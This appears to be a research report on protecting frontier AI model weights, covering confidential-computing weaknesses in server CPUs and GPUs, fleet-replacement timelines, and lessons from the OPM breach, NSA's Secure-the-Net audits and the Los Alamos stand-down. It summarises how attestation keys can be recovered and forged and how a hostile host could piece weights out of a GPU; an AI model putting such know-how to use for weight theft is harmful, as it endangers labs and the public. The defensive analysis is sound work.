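The attack works because Intel's and AMD's server CPUs encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted result. The researchers watched for repeats and recovered secret keys, including attestation keys from fully updated machines. An attacker with a CPU's attestation key can sign a false statement that the machine is protected. The researchers used this to run AI jobs on NVIDIA GPUs with no protection, and they didn't need to extract a key from the GPU.

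Chip designers had accepted this weakness in exchange for speed. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that deterministic encryption let server chips protect terabytes of memory with very low overhead. An older Intel design for consumer computers varied the encryption with every write and resisted this kind of attack, according to *TEE Anchor* (2026). Giving server CPUs the same resistance requires changing the encryption engine inside the chip. SC Media reported that neither Intel nor AMD planned to issue a mitigation.

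Much of the protection survives TEE.fail, because the attacker has to open the server. Someone who has only stolen an administrator's password can't insert a device into a guarded data center. According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to AMD's version of the technology, the customer therefore distrusts the cloud company as the operator of the software but trusts it to guard the building.

Even if guards protect a lab's servers, an attacker could buy a similar server, extract its key at home, and use the key to pose as a protected machine. A lab can prevent this by accepting attestation only from machines on its own list. *TEE Anchor* proposes a related defense in which an organization vouches for its machines.

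The published promises are also hard to interpret. Nertney and Mandakolathur list protection against "basic physical attacks", such as devices on the memory bus, as a goal for NVIDIA's GPUs, but exclude "sophisticated" physical attacks. Two months after the latest version of their paper, TEE.fail succeeded with a cheap device on the memory bus. The GPU's own memory is harder to reach because it sits inside the chip package, but the GPU's protection also relies on the host.

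An old host can weaken the security of a newer GPU even if the attacker has no physical access to the machine. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracts the secret from which AMD's EPYC Milan processors derive their attestation keys. An attacker with that secret can make a vulnerable processor appear fully updated. Milan is on NVIDIA's list of supported hosts for eight-GPU H100 systems, so a lab could enable confidential computing, pass every check, and still be using an untrustworthy host.

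### What the SL5 draft asks of chips

The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues calls for an AI chip that protects the weights even when an attacker controls the host. The chip itself would control whether the host could read its memory, and would refuse to run code without an approved signature. It would also detect tampering around its computing cores and memory, where the weights must be unencrypted during use.

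The researchers find that Blackwell falls short because its memory isolation and code checks depend on the host CPU's TEE. They also object that commercial threat models exclude physical attack. That objection is slightly too sweeping given NVIDIA's wording about basic attacks, but TEE.fail supports their concern.

Another gap is the composition attack, in which a hostile host combines operations that are harmless alone. Suppose a GPU is allowed to copy numbers, add them and return certain results to the host. The host might arrange these operations so that they copy the weights, piece by piece, into an area it can read. Checking a signature on each operation doesn't prevent this. RAND's experts had much the same worry about a function that returns a single weight.

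Thiergart and colleagues suggest two remedies. One comes from Ascend-CC, a research design that leaves the host CPU out of the trusted computing base and checks the order of operations inside the chip. The other is to combine many operations into a single larger program and verify that it leaks nothing. A lab could do the second without the chip maker's help, but researchers who invent new operations every week would repeatedly have to wait for verification.

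Hardware features take years to develop, and customers can influence a design only early on. The draft leaves open whether suitable chips will arrive in time for its target of 2028 or 2029. The draft predates the start of Vera Rubin's full production, but NVIDIA's description still includes the CPU in the protected environment, so the dependence on the host probably remains.

Experts outside the task force also consider this work important. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and specialists, who ranked confidential computing fourth in importance for AI security. They ranked a tamper-proof module for weights, which RAND had wanted in 2024, eighth.

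### How long old chips stay

Once a better chip is on sale, the old ones may run for years. Companies spread the cost of a server over its expected useful life, a practice called depreciation, so their accounts give a rough idea of how long they plan to keep it. The large operators were using these periods in late 2025:

| Company | Useful life of servers | Most recent change by then |
|---|---|---|
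| Alphabet | 6 years | Raised from 4 in 2023 |
| Microsoft | Up to 6 years | Raised from 4 in fiscal year 2023 |
| Meta | 5.5 years for most | Raised from 5 in January 2025 |
| Amazon | 5 years for some, 6 for others | Cut from 6 to 5 for some in January 2025 |

Amazon said it made its cut because technology was developing faster, particularly in AI. In November 2025, the investor Michael Burry argued that the other companies should do the same. He said they shouldn't depreciate chips over six years when the product cycle is two or three, and estimated that large operators would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. NVIDIA replied that customers' experience supported depreciation periods of four to six years, and that A100s from 2020 were still in heavy use.

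Burry and NVIDIA could both be largely right, since a chip may run for six years and earn little in the last three. Its security matters for as long as anyone loads model weights onto it. The long lifetimes that NVIDIA defends are therefore a security problem for labs, because the A100 has no confidential computing.

Hardware failures won't quickly remove older chips from service. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s, according to its 2024 paper on the Llama 3 models. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of them and faulty GPU memory another 72, which together amount to about 9 faults per 100 chips a year. Even if every fault had destroyed a chip and the rate had stayed constant, more than 60 percent of the chips would still have been working after five years.

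### A simple fleet model

A short calculation shows how quickly a new feature spreads. Suppose an operator keeps every machine for *L* years and its purchases grow at a continuous rate *g*. A new security feature appears, and every machine bought afterwards has it. After *t* years, machines aged between *t* and *L* still lack the feature. Their share of the fleet is:

(*e*^(−*gt*) − *e*^(−*gL*)) / (1 − *e*^(−*gL*))

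With no growth, this becomes (*L* − *t*)/*L*. If purchases double every year, *g* is about 0.69. The table assumes that machines last five years.

| Years since launch | Share without the feature, no growth | Purchases grow 50% a year | Purchases double yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 62% | 48% |
| 2 | 60% | 36% | 23% |
| 3 | 40% | 19% | 10% |
| 4 | 20% | 8% | 3% |

Fast growth also makes the dispute about useful life matter less. In a fleet with no growth, changing the assumed life from three years to six raises the unprotected share two years after launch from 33 to 67 percent. If purchases double yearly, the same change raises it only from 14 to 24 percent.

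Growth reduces old machines' share of a fleet, but more of them remain in service than if purchases had stayed flat. Suppose an operator has 100,000 machines at launch and its purchases have been doubling every year. Two years later it has 400,000 machines, and about 90,000 of them are old. With flat purchases, only 60,000 old machines would remain, because more of the original fleet would have reached retirement age.

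A lab copies the same weights to many machines, and a thief needs only one copy, so the weights are only as safe as they are on the least protected machine. If 23 percent of the machines that serve a model lack a protection, upgrading the other 77 percent gives the lab less than 77 percent of the benefit of upgrading them all.

The model optimistically assumes that everyone switches to the new chip on launch day. If purchases double yearly and an operator keeps taking deliveries of the old chip for another six months, the unprotected share after two years is 33 percent instead of 23. But counting machines can also overstate the problem, because each newer chip does more work. NVIDIA advertises that Vera Rubin has ten times its predecessor's throughput on AI agent tasks, so old chips may be a much smaller share of a fleet's computing power than of its machines.

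### What a lab can do with old machines

The most useful partial remedy is to keep the most sensitive weights off old machines. Attestation can enforce this if the lab's key server releases the decryption key only to newer chips. The old machines can process data, run small models or serve models whose theft would do little harm. In the doubling example, the lab would have 310,000 machines for its best model after two years. But one year after launch, only 52 percent of the fleet would qualify, and a lab short of computing power might find the rule hard to keep. The lab would also have to apply the rule to every copy of the weights, including copies that evaluation teams make.

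Replacing the host CPU can help if it is the only weak part, as with an H100 GPU attached to an EPYC Milan CPU. AMD's next generation of server processors uses a different socket and different memory, so the operator would have to replace the whole host board. In NVIDIA's newest designs, the CPU and GPUs share a board, so replacing one means replacing both. A new host wouldn't stop the TEE.fail attack unless its memory encryption had changed.

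Network cards are easier to change. NVIDIA says its BlueField-4 cards can enforce network rules and encrypt traffic at up to 800 gigabits a second without using the host CPU. A card like this could limit what leaves a machine even after an intruder has taken over the host, provided the intruder can't change the card's settings. This would make it much harder to remove a terabyte of weights, though it wouldn't stop someone from reading them inside the machine.

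Firmware updates cost less than new equipment and can fix some flaws or switch on dormant features, but they cannot give an A100 the H100's protected memory. They also require operators to take machines out of service and retest their software.

A lab can also retire old machines early. Suppose an operator bought 50,000 GPUs two years ago for $40,000 each, including their share of the servers. If the operator depreciates them evenly over six years, $1.33 billion of the original $2 billion is still on the books, compared with $667 million over three years. If Burry is right about how fast chips lose their value, early retirement costs less than most operators' accounts suggest. The actual loss is the value of the work the chips could still have done, minus their resale price.

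In the last quarter of 2024, Amazon recorded about $920 million in accelerated depreciation and related charges for servers and networking equipment that it retired early. It did so for commercial reasons. A lab would find it harder to justify such a charge for security alone, especially when the benefit would go mostly to others. Many labs also rent their chips on long contracts, so they would have to persuade a cloud company to replace machines that are still profitable.

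## Audits of US federal agencies since the OPM breach

US federal agencies have spent decades adding protection to old systems, and their auditors publish much of what they find. Large agencies have an inspector general, an internal watchdog who also reports to Congress, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits agencies on Congress's behalf. These audit reports cover whole organizations over many years, including the years before anyone acted. One of the fullest records is of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, which in 2014 also ran background investigations for security clearances.

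### What the attackers took

In March 2014, OPM learned from US-CERT, the government's computer emergency team, that a hacker was copying data from its network. A case study by ODNI, the office that coordinates the US intelligence agencies, describes what followed. The hacker took manuals that amounted to a map of OPM's systems and their key users, and OPM monitored his activity. In May, a second hacker logged in with a contractor's credentials, installed malware and created a backdoor. OPM expelled the first hacker but didn't know about the second. Between July 2014 and March 2015, personnel files, clearance files and fingerprints left the network. OPM didn't discover the theft until April 2015.

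The House Oversight Committee's *The OPM Data Breach* (2016), a report by the committee's majority staff, found that attackers had taken the personnel records of 4.2 million people and the background investigation data of 21.5 million. SecurityWeek reported that investigators believed the attackers were based in China, and that the stolen data included the fingerprints of 5.6 million people, which cannot be replaced.

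### The warnings

The inspector general had warned since at least 2005 that hackers could easily get into OPM's systems, according to SecurityWeek's account of the House report. Esser (2015), from the inspector general's office, gave Congress the details in *Statement of Michael R. Esser*. In fiscal year 2007, the auditors reported a "material weakness", their most serious grade, because OPM lacked security policies. Two years later they added that nobody had central authority to enforce such policies. Each program office ran its own systems, and the person responsible for security often had another full-time job and no security background.

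OPM began to centralize its security work in 2012, and in fiscal year 2014 the auditors rated the problem less serious than before. Both hackers got into the network before the end of that fiscal year. The auditors were right that management had improved, but their rating measured how OPM organized its security and couldn't show whether an intruder was already in the network.

Other findings got worse. Every federal system needs an authorization, a formal assessment that it is safe enough to operate. In fiscal year 2014, 21 of OPM's 47 major systems were due for one, and 11 of those missed the deadline but kept running. Two of the 11 were support systems that hosted over 65 percent of the systems OPM operated itself. Two more belonged to the office that handled background investigations. Another, co-owned by the inspector general's office, tracked whether OPM had carried out audit recommendations.

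In November 2014, the inspector general recommended that OPM consider shutting down the systems that lacked authorization. OPM shut down none of them. At a House hearing in June 2015, OPM's director, Katherine Archuleta, said she had to consider all the work that depended on them. She also pointed out that the attackers were already inside when the recommendation came. But the theft continued until March 2015, so a shutdown in November might still have saved some of the data.

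A shutdown would also have disrupted payments to federal retirees and reimbursements to health insurers, which OPM's computers handled. The State Department had a similar disruption that same June, when a hardware failure halted visa processing for 13 days. GAO's *Agencies Need to Develop Modernization Plans for Critical Legacy Systems* (2019) put the resulting backlog at 650,000 visas.

### Why OPM could not simply encrypt its files

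One of the two reasons Archuleta gave for leaving the data unencrypted was that encryption was "not feasible" on networks that were too old. Donna Seymour, OPM's chief information officer, said it was difficult or impossible on some systems that were 25 to 30 years old and written in COBOL, an early business programming language, according to *Lawmakers worry US OPM breaches endanger national security*. Such programs are often written to read a Social Security number as nine plain digits in a fixed position. Encryption usually makes the number longer and changes its sort order, so programmers may have to change every program that reads, searches or prints it.

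Archuleta's other reason was that an attacker with valid credentials can often decrypt the data anyway. A system that decrypts files for authorized users will also decrypt them for anyone who has stolen their passwords. Federal Times' *Contractor breach gave hackers keys to OPM data* (2015) reports that the intruders had a login taken from the background-check contractor KeyPoint, and that it also opened encrypted files. Encryption would still have helped against someone who copied the raw database without logging in to the application.

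Strong login, which requires more than a password, was the better defense against a stolen password. Federal policy had required every system to accept the government's smart card by the start of fiscal year 2012. By September 2014, over 95 percent of OPM's workstations required the card to join the network, but none of its 47 major applications did, so an intruder who had got onto the network another way needed only a username and password to log in to each application. To fix this, OPM would have had to rework applications that different program offices had built and managed separately.

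The 95 percent figure also left out people logging in remotely, who did not need a second proof of identity until early 2015. The House committee concluded that this requirement "would have precluded continued access by the intruder" (quoted in Krebs on Security, 2016). That is plausible if OPM had introduced it before May 2014. After that, it might have achieved less because the second hacker had installed a backdoor.

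OPM also lacked an accurate central list of its servers and databases. It had tools to scan its servers for flaws every month, but some scans failed because the tools lacked the right credentials, and OPM did not scan some servers at all. Another tool, meant to correlate signs of attack across the agency, received data from only 80 percent of the major systems. Still, newly installed tools revealed the second intrusion, which had begun before OPM had them.

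### The 30-day sprint

In June 2015 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agency spending and security policy, gave agencies 30 days to fix some basic weaknesses. They had to patch critical flaws, identify their most valuable systems, cut the number of privileged users (those with administrator powers) and greatly expand the use of strong login methods.

The White House's *Strengthening & Enhancing Federal Cybersecurity for the 21st Century* reports that the share of all civilian agency users with strong login rose from 42 to 72 percent. Among privileged users, it rose from 33 to nearly 75 percent, and thirteen of the largest agencies reached nearly 95 percent. By the end of October, the overall share was above 80 percent, according to *Modernizing Federal Cybersecurity* (2015) by Tony Scott, then the federal chief information officer.

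The starting figures came from the agencies' previous quarterly reports, so some of the increase may have happened before the sprint began. Even so, agencies made more progress in a few months than they had in the years since the original deadline. They could move quickly because they had already issued smart cards to their staff and mainly had to require their use. Every agency was working on the same control, and OMB published the results.

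The share rose by 30 percentage points during the sprint but by only about 8 in the next three months, probably because agencies had dealt with the easy accounts first. The percentages count users, not the routes an attacker might take, so an agency could match OPM's score on workstations and still accept a password alone at every important application.

Scott wrote that the sprint's follow-up plan would help put the federal house in order but "does not re-architect the house".

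### Replacing OPM's infrastructure

After the March 2014 intrusion, OPM planned to add protection to its existing systems without moving them. Partway through, it decided instead to build a separate enclave and move everything into it. Patrick McFarland, OPM's inspector general, thought the matter too urgent to wait for an ordinary audit, and he described the plan and its problems in *Flash Audit Alert* (2015).

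The project had four phases:

1. Tactical: strengthen the existing network with new security tools.
2. Shell: build the new environment in two commercial data centers.
3. Migration: move every application, after rebuilding it to work with the new security features.
4. Cleanup: switch off the old equipment.

By June 2015, OPM had finished the first phase and most of the second. It estimated that the two phases would cost about $93 million, with $67 million of that charged to its own program offices. The estimate left out migration, which McFarland expected to be complex, expensive and slow. When his staff asked how OPM would pay for migration, officials replied, in essence, that they would find the money somehow.

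OPM expected migration to take 18 to 24 months. McFarland called this "overly optimistic", partly because OPM was still working out which applications it had to move. He also pointed to a single financial application that OPM had started moving off its mainframe in fiscal year 2009. That project was fairly well managed, but it took two years and cost more than $30 million. Ten such moves would cost over $300 million. At a House Oversight Committee (2015) hearing, chairman Jason Chaffetz said OPM had spent roughly $577 million on all its information technology since 2008, about 80 percent of it on old systems, which left about $115 million for everything new.

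OPM said the emergency justified its haste. McFarland accepted this for the tactical phase but not for the later phases, which would take years anyway. If the money ran out halfway, OPM would have to support the old and new environments indefinitely, and he warned that splitting its staff between them could make both less secure. This is a serious objection to enclaves in general, since an organization gets the full benefit only after it has closed the old route.

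OPM rejected McFarland's recommendation to prepare a full business case first. That September, he still rated the project at "high risk" of failure, according to a Washington Post story reposted on the mailing list BreachExchange (2015). FedScoop's *OIG pans OPM's most recent IT modernization plan* reports that the first attempt failed, and that OPM's next plan, submitted in December 2017, still omitted the total cost and key security information. Nextgov's *After Huge Hack, OPM Still Hasn't Learned Its Lesson* (2017) reports that in August 2017, more than two years after the breach, GAO found that OPM still stored unencrypted data in one of its most valuable systems and sent unencrypted data in and out of another.

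### GAO's lists of critical old systems

Many other agencies were in the same position as OPM. For its 2019 report, GAO asked 24 agencies which old systems most needed modernizing, and they named 65. GAO scored each system on factors including age, running costs, vendor support and security risk, then picked the ten with the highest scores. One Homeland Security system had 168 known vulnerabilities that posed a high or critical risk to the network.

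GAO audited the ten systems again in 2025. Kevin Walsh said in GAO's interview about the new audit, *Which Critical Government IT Systems Are Most In Need of Modernization?* (2025), that agencies had finished modernizing three of them. FedScoop's *The GAO flagged 10 'critical' legacy IT systems* (2025) names the three agencies and gives some of the expected dates for the others.

| Agency | System's age in 2019 (years) | Modernization plan in 2019 | Status in July 2025 |
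|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | 14 | Complete | Finished |
| Small Business Administration | 17 | Incomplete | Finished |
| OPM | 34 | Incomplete | Finished |
| Education | 46 | None | Expected September 2025 |
| Transportation | 35 | None | Expected 2026 |
| Health and Human Services | 50 | None | Expected in about a decade |
| Homeland Security | 8–11 | Incomplete | No date |
| Interior | 18 | Complete | Unfinished |
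| Treasury | 51 | Incomplete | Unfinished |
| Social Security | 45 | Incomplete | Unfinished |

If agencies kept finishing the same proportion every six years, half of the ten would still be unfinished after almost twelve years. GAO chose the hardest cases, though, so this pace isn't typical of government technology. The same 24 agencies gave GAO 94 examples of modernizations they considered successful from the previous five years.

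GAO emphasizes planning. It counted a plan as complete only if it included milestones, a description of the work and arrangements for the old system. One of the two agencies with complete plans had finished by 2025, as had two of the eight without them, so a complete plan didn't guarantee a quick finish. But ten systems are too few to show how much planning helps, and the agencies may have improved their plans after 2019.

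A system's age is also a poor guide to how soon the work on it will be finished. Homeland Security's system was the youngest on the list and still had no completion date six years later, while OPM had finished work on a system more than three times as old.

In 2025, GAO named the 11 systems most in need of modernization. Eight used old programming languages and seven had known vulnerabilities, some of which agencies could not fix without replacing the system. Agencies had complete modernization plans for three of the systems, partial plans for six and none for two. Walsh also said that obscurity does not protect old machines, because China, Russia, Iran or North Korea would learn 1980s technology even if ordinary criminals may not bother.

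About 80 percent of federal technology spending goes to operating and maintaining existing systems. GAO reported that share in 2019, when agencies planned to spend over $90 billion a year, and again in 2025, when they spent over $100 billion. This leaves little for replacing old systems, and even less when their running costs rise each year. The figure does not measure security debt, because it includes the running costs of good modern systems as well as old ones.

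### A fund for modernization

In 2016, the White House proposed a $3.1 billion fund to help agencies replace old technology, according to the Benton Institute's *The President's National Cybersecurity Plan*. Congress later created the Technology Modernization Fund, which received a little over $1 billion from fiscal year 2018 through 2025, roughly a thousandth of federal technology spending over that period.

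GAO's *Technology Modernization Fund* (2026) found that the fund's board had put about $1.03 billion into 68 projects by June 2025. The average of $15 million per project is half of what OPM spent moving one financial application. Agencies had canceled seven projects. They expected another 24 to save a total of $1.06 billion, but had realized only $13.5 million of those savings. Nearly all the rest was to come from projects that agencies didn't expect to save money until fiscal year 2027 or later.

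The low savings so far are therefore unsurprising, and many of the other projects aimed at benefits such as better security. The finished projects are a better test, and four of the six that had promised savings were falling short. The reasons officials gave included dropped features and migration that cost more than planned. McFarland had warned OPM about migration costs eleven years earlier.

### The zero-trust mandate

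The 2016 House report recommended that agencies move toward zero trust. Walsh compares the older approach to a castle where guards check visitors at the gate and then let them wander. Under zero trust, the guards would check visitors at every door.

In Executive Order 14028 of May 2021, President Biden ordered civilian agencies to start moving to zero trust. Shalanda Young, then acting director of OMB, turned the order into specific goals in memorandum M-22-09, *Moving the U.S. Government Toward Zero Trust Cybersecurity Principles* (Young, 2022). The memorandum set a deadline of September 2024, the end of fiscal year 2024. The goals follow the five pillars of CISA's zero-trust scale.

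| Pillar | What agencies had to do by September 2024 |
|---|---|
| Identity | Give staff centrally managed accounts and a login method that resists phishing |
| Devices | List every device they operate, and detect and respond to attacks on it |
| Networks | Encrypt internal web traffic and address lookups, and begin dividing the network into isolated parts |
| Applications | Treat every application as if it were open to the internet, and test it rigorously |
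| Data | Follow a shared path toward controls based on data categories, and log activity across the agency |

Several goals address OPM's failures. Young required agencies to enforce strong login at each application instead of at the network's edge, which would have covered the 47 applications that still accepted passwords. Agencies also had to stop accepting one-time codes and phone prompts from their own staff, because a convincing fake website can trick people into giving up the codes or approving the prompts.

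Young told agencies to pay for the first two fiscal years from their existing budgets or sources such as the modernization fund, and to submit a budget estimate for the third. New budget money for the 32-month program could therefore arrive only in its final 12 months.

The goals also stopped well short of full zero trust. The Office of Management and Budget's *Federal Zero Trust Strategy* (2022) describes the aim as "early zero trust maturity" in a transition lasting several years. An agency could meet the network goal by starting to carry out a plan, so it could report high compliance while its most important old system worked much as before.

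GAO's 2025 audit found that ten months after the deadline, eight of the 11 most critical old systems still couldn't implement techniques such as zero trust. Walsh said that agencies have until 2033 to make this possible. That date applies only to the worst systems, and it is 12 years after the executive order and 17 after the House report. The Defense Department has a separate zero-trust target of 2027.

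### Which causes carry over to an AI lab

Auditors and officials blame a lack of money more than anything else. Scott cited "decades of underfunding" and years of uncertain budgets. Agencies with incomplete plans mostly told GAO that they lacked resources, including budget and leadership, according to Nextgov's *GAO* (2021). A frontier lab has a large advantage because its executives can approve $100 million in a week, without an annual appropriation or a legal requirement to hold an open competition. Where agencies were simply waiting for funds, federal timelines probably overstate how long a lab would take.

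Even a rich organization can reproduce OPM's problem internally. OPM charged its program offices for much of the new environment, then expected them to pay for moving their own applications. A lab does something similar if its security team builds an enclave and tells each research team to rewrite its own scripts. The researchers lose weeks of work to a project that mostly benefits others, so they have good reason to move last.

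The problem of missing inventories applies more fully to AI labs. OPM could not estimate the migration because it didn't know everything it had, and a lab that has lost track of its checkpoints, service accounts and stored keys would be in the same position. A lab's systems are younger, and many of the people who wrote them still work there or are easy to reach. But researchers change their code so often that an accurate list may be out of date within weeks. Relying on the systems being young is also risky, since Homeland Security's system was only about a decade old when GAO first listed it.

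The agencies' staffing problems apply only partly to AI labs. Labs don't depend on scarce COBOL programmers, and they can outbid the government for security engineers. But new hires need time to learn a particular system, and the few engineers who already understand a lab's training software are also needed for the next model. A fast-growing lab could easily end up with OPM's old arrangement, in which people handled security alongside another full-time job.

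Exemptions may be the problem most likely to carry over to AI labs. Esser thought one main reason for OPM's late authorizations was that system owners faced no consequences. His office recommended shutting down unauthorized systems and including compliance in the owners' performance standards. Young's memorandum also allowed some exceptions, letting agencies use temporary passwords as a stopgap on highly privileged systems they couldn't soon modernize. Such exceptions are often sensible individually, but the systems that most need them tend to be the ones an organization is least able to interrupt, and those often hold what an attacker wants. At a lab, the equivalent of OPM's unauthorized support systems would be the training cluster or the serving fleet, and an executive would have to be willing to stop a training run or turn customers away when one of them failed its review.

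## Reports on secret agencies and weapons laboratories told to tighten

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, and Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, had much stronger security than OPM to begin with. Both already had guards, security clearances and separate classified networks when they set out to tighten security, and both still struggled. They are a better guide than OPM to what an AI lab would face once it had basic security in place.

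### The NSA's Secure-the-Net program

Between August 2012 and May 2013, Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor in Hawaii, copied about 1.5 million classified and sensitive documents. In June 2013 the agency began a program called Secure-the-Net, which came to include 40 measures. The NSA's director wanted them all finished by June 2015, but that month the agency told Congress's intelligence committees that it had finished 34.

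Congress asked for an outside check, so auditors from the Department of Defense Inspector General visited four sites and examined seven of the measures for *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016).

| Measure | What the auditors found in 2016 |
|---|---|
| Design a new model for administrators' access | Done, with tiers of access that depend on the task |
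| Count the system administrators | Done, and some users lost access they didn't need |
| Require two authorized people for access to data centers | Partly done, with unlocked server racks at three of the four sites |
| Make administrators prove their identity in two ways | Partly done, with some high-risk users left out |
| Monitor privileged users with software | Not done effectively |
| Reduce the number of privileged users | Not done effectively, and the number rose |
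| Reduce the number of people allowed to move data on removable media | Not done effectively, and the number rose |

The auditors chose these seven because they seemed riskier than the rest, so the results are weak evidence about the other 33. The two finished measures consisted mostly of planning and counting. The other five affected equipment in use or people's daily work, and three years after the breach the NSA had not completed any of them. Even the new access model took 18 months.

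The unlocked racks left a gap in the two-person access control. Two-person access keeps a lone employee out of the room, but the racks inside should also be locked in case one of the pair is dishonest or distracted. Locks are cheap, but someone has to decide who holds the keys, and the NSA had no guidance on that.

### A reduction with no starting number

The NSA recorded that it had finished reducing the number of privileged users in July 2013, a month after the program began. The auditors repeatedly asked how many there had been before and after, but officials couldn't produce the records. They had tracked privileged users in a manually updated spreadsheet, which they no longer had. The agency also manually kept a list of data transfer agents, the people allowed to move data on removable media, and that file had become corrupted in the months before the breach.

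The NSA then withdrew privileged access from some users and made them justify getting it back. It also made all the data transfer agents reapply. Suppose an agency guesses that it has 1,000 data transfer agents, makes them all reapply, and approves 700. It can report a 30 percent cut, but if the true number was 650, more people have access than before.

The NSA compared its new count of data transfer agents with an earlier estimate that it admitted it couldn't support, and declared the measure complete in March 2014. The number of agents rose over the next 12 months, and the number of privileged users rose steadily once people began to re-enroll. The public version of the audit redacts the figures, so outsiders can't tell how large either increase was.

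The Department of Defense Inspector General thought the NSA should have used its new count of privileged users as a baseline for reducing their number. The NSA's deputy chief information officer answered that the agency re-enrolled data transfer agents to identify and vet them, not to have fewer of them. That is a reasonable aim, and knowing who has access may be more useful than reducing the total. Reapplication also lets people defend permissions they rarely use, which tend not to show up in usage logs. But people reapply only once, so privilege creep would probably resume soon afterward.

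The auditors blamed the lack of an overall plan. The deputy said the agency was "more concerned with taking an action than assessing specific risks." It did not complete a risk assessment until April 2016, and in some cases staff declared a measure complete before writing the internal report on it. The NSA replied that it had needed to act fast, that finishing everything by June 2015 had not been feasible, and that it had greatly improved its security while keeping a huge and constantly changing network running. The auditors accepted that the work was urgent but still wanted a plan. McFarland had taken a similar view of OPM's emergency a year earlier.

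Two-person access remained a problem at the NSA for years. Defense One (2019) reported that the agency's inspector general had found data centers and equipment rooms without proper two-person controls. Burgess (2022), in *NSA OIG Report Card to Congress Highlights Insider Threat Program Issues*, listed the same shortcoming in almost the same words, so this may be one old finding that the agency had not closed. The NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* for April to September 2021 describes a separate audit of insider threats, which found weaknesses that made it easier to remove classified material. The report also mentions problems that recurred across 57 site inspections between 2014 and 2020.

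Inspectors can establish whether a control is in place, but they usually can't tell whether it has kept attackers out. For example, they can find a server rack unlocked without learning whether a thief has ever opened it. Government Executive's *NSA Still Vulnerable to Insider Threats, Watchdog Found* (2017) reports that the audit came only weeks after a breach involving the NSA's own hacking tools. The audit was not an investigation of that breach, so it is no evidence that the missing controls would have prevented it. A perfect audit also would not have proved that the agency had no spies.

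### Stopping work at Los Alamos

On July 7, 2004, staff at Los Alamos reported two classified computer disks missing. A week later, a laser partially blinded an undergraduate who was not wearing eye protection. On July 16, the laboratory's director, Peter Nanos, suspended all work not designated as critical.

GAO's *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005) describes how the laboratory resumed work. The laboratory's managers worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that oversees the weapons laboratories, to sort 384 activities by risk.

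| Risk | Number of activities | When they could resume normal work |
|---|---|---|
| Low, such as office work | 341 | All by August 18, 2004 |
| Moderate, such as light laboratory work | 25 | 83% by October 25, all by December 16 |
| High, such as work with nuclear materials or classified disks | 18 | 21% by October 25, 47% by December 16, 78% by February 3, 2005, the last by May 27 |

Almost nine-tenths of the activities had resumed within five weeks, though the last took more than ten months. The high-risk group included much of the nuclear weapons work that is Los Alamos's main purpose. Some urgent work continued under special oversight, but it eventually had to pass the same reviews.

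Before a moderate or high-risk activity could restart, its staff assessed its safety and security. A board of senior managers and NNSA officials then reviewed the assessment, and both the director and NNSA's site manager had to approve the restart. The teams found 430 problems that they had to fix before restarting and 3,047 that could wait.

### Why the cost estimates differ threefold

Los Alamos estimated the cost of the stand-down at $121 million, and NNSA estimated it at $370 million at most. Neither could determine the actual cost, because for the first several months staff did not record the time they spent on it. The laboratory estimated that reconstructing only the records since October would have taken about 16,000 hours and $1.6 million.

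GAO illustrates the difference with a hypothetical unit that pays $10,000 a day in wages. Its staff spend 40 percent of their time on low-risk work, 50 percent on moderate-risk work and 10 percent on high-risk work.

| Stage | Daily cost by the laboratory's method | Daily cost by NNSA's method |
|---|---|---|
| All work stopped | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Low-risk work resumed | $6,000 | $10,000 |
| Only high-risk work stopped | $1,000 | $10,000 |

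NNSA counted the whole unit as stopped until its last activity resumed, and acknowledged that this made its estimate too high. It also included $154 million for administration and other support. The laboratory left out support staff who had returned to work but were supporting programs that were still stopped. Including them would have raised its estimate to about $155 million, which would still have left out the months that review board members spent on the restart.

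The true cost was probably well above $121 million and well below $370 million, or between 6 and 18 percent of the laboratory's $2 billion annual budget. Neither estimate covers the 3,047 later repairs. A laboratory spokesman quoted in Physics Today's *LANL Resumes Work, Morale Stays Low* (2004) said the stoppage "didn't cost anything above normal operating costs." That was roughly true of the payroll, but it leaves out the research that scientists didn't do while being paid.

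### What slipped

The program to refurbish the W76, a Navy warhead, held its final design review three months late but kept its 2007 delivery date. An X-ray facility for studying test implosions fell six months behind. Scientists could not do classified computing for two months, although the supercomputers stayed on and other laboratories could use them. Researchers from around the world lost at least 135 days of magnet time at a shared physics facility, and Los Alamos flew some of them home.

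Delays also spread to places that hadn't stopped work. Sandia, another weapons laboratory, could not make 300 neutron generators, a component of every nuclear weapon, because Los Alamos had stopped supplying a part. The Pantex weapons plant finished two hazard studies three to six months late, mainly because nobody could access information stored on the disks. An AI lab that closed its checkpoint stores would similarly delay evaluation teams and outside testers.

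Program managers told GAO that almost every program had recovered by the end of September 2005. The programs did so partly by dropping less important tests, sending staff to work at other sites and cutting the time for analyzing results. In the W88 warhead program, staff had to make 12 months' worth of plutonium cores in 10 months. The managers had an interest in reporting a recovery, but Navy officials also expected their deliveries on time. But the programs had much less slack left, so an unexpected test result could still have caused a delay.

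### The disks that never existed

Investigators concluded that the two missing disks had never existed. Someone had entered inventory numbers for them in advance, and employees later falsified the records to hide the mistake. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *Los Alamos Shutdown Costly*, two employees had signed an inventory sheet without taking an inventory. Thousands of staff joined the search. NNSA cut $5.1 million from the University of California's $8.7 million annual fee for running the laboratory.

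An auditor who relied on the inventory sheet would have found both disks accounted for. The laboratory had a rule and paperwork showing that people followed it, but the paperwork was false. The error caused a false alarm in this case, but a false inventory could just as easily hide a theft.

Officials blamed a culture in which scientists thought safety and security rules too cumbersome. *The assault on Los Alamos National Laboratory* (Gusterson, 2011) instead blames the way the laboratory stored its disks. Gusterson, an anthropologist who has studied weapons scientists since 1987, was writing about an earlier incident in 2000, when two missing disks turned up behind a copying machine. Los Alamos made scientists spread over several mesas return their disks to a central store, which almost guaranteed that some would go missing. Livermore avoided the problem partly by putting much of its classified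 data on a secure network that didn't need disks.

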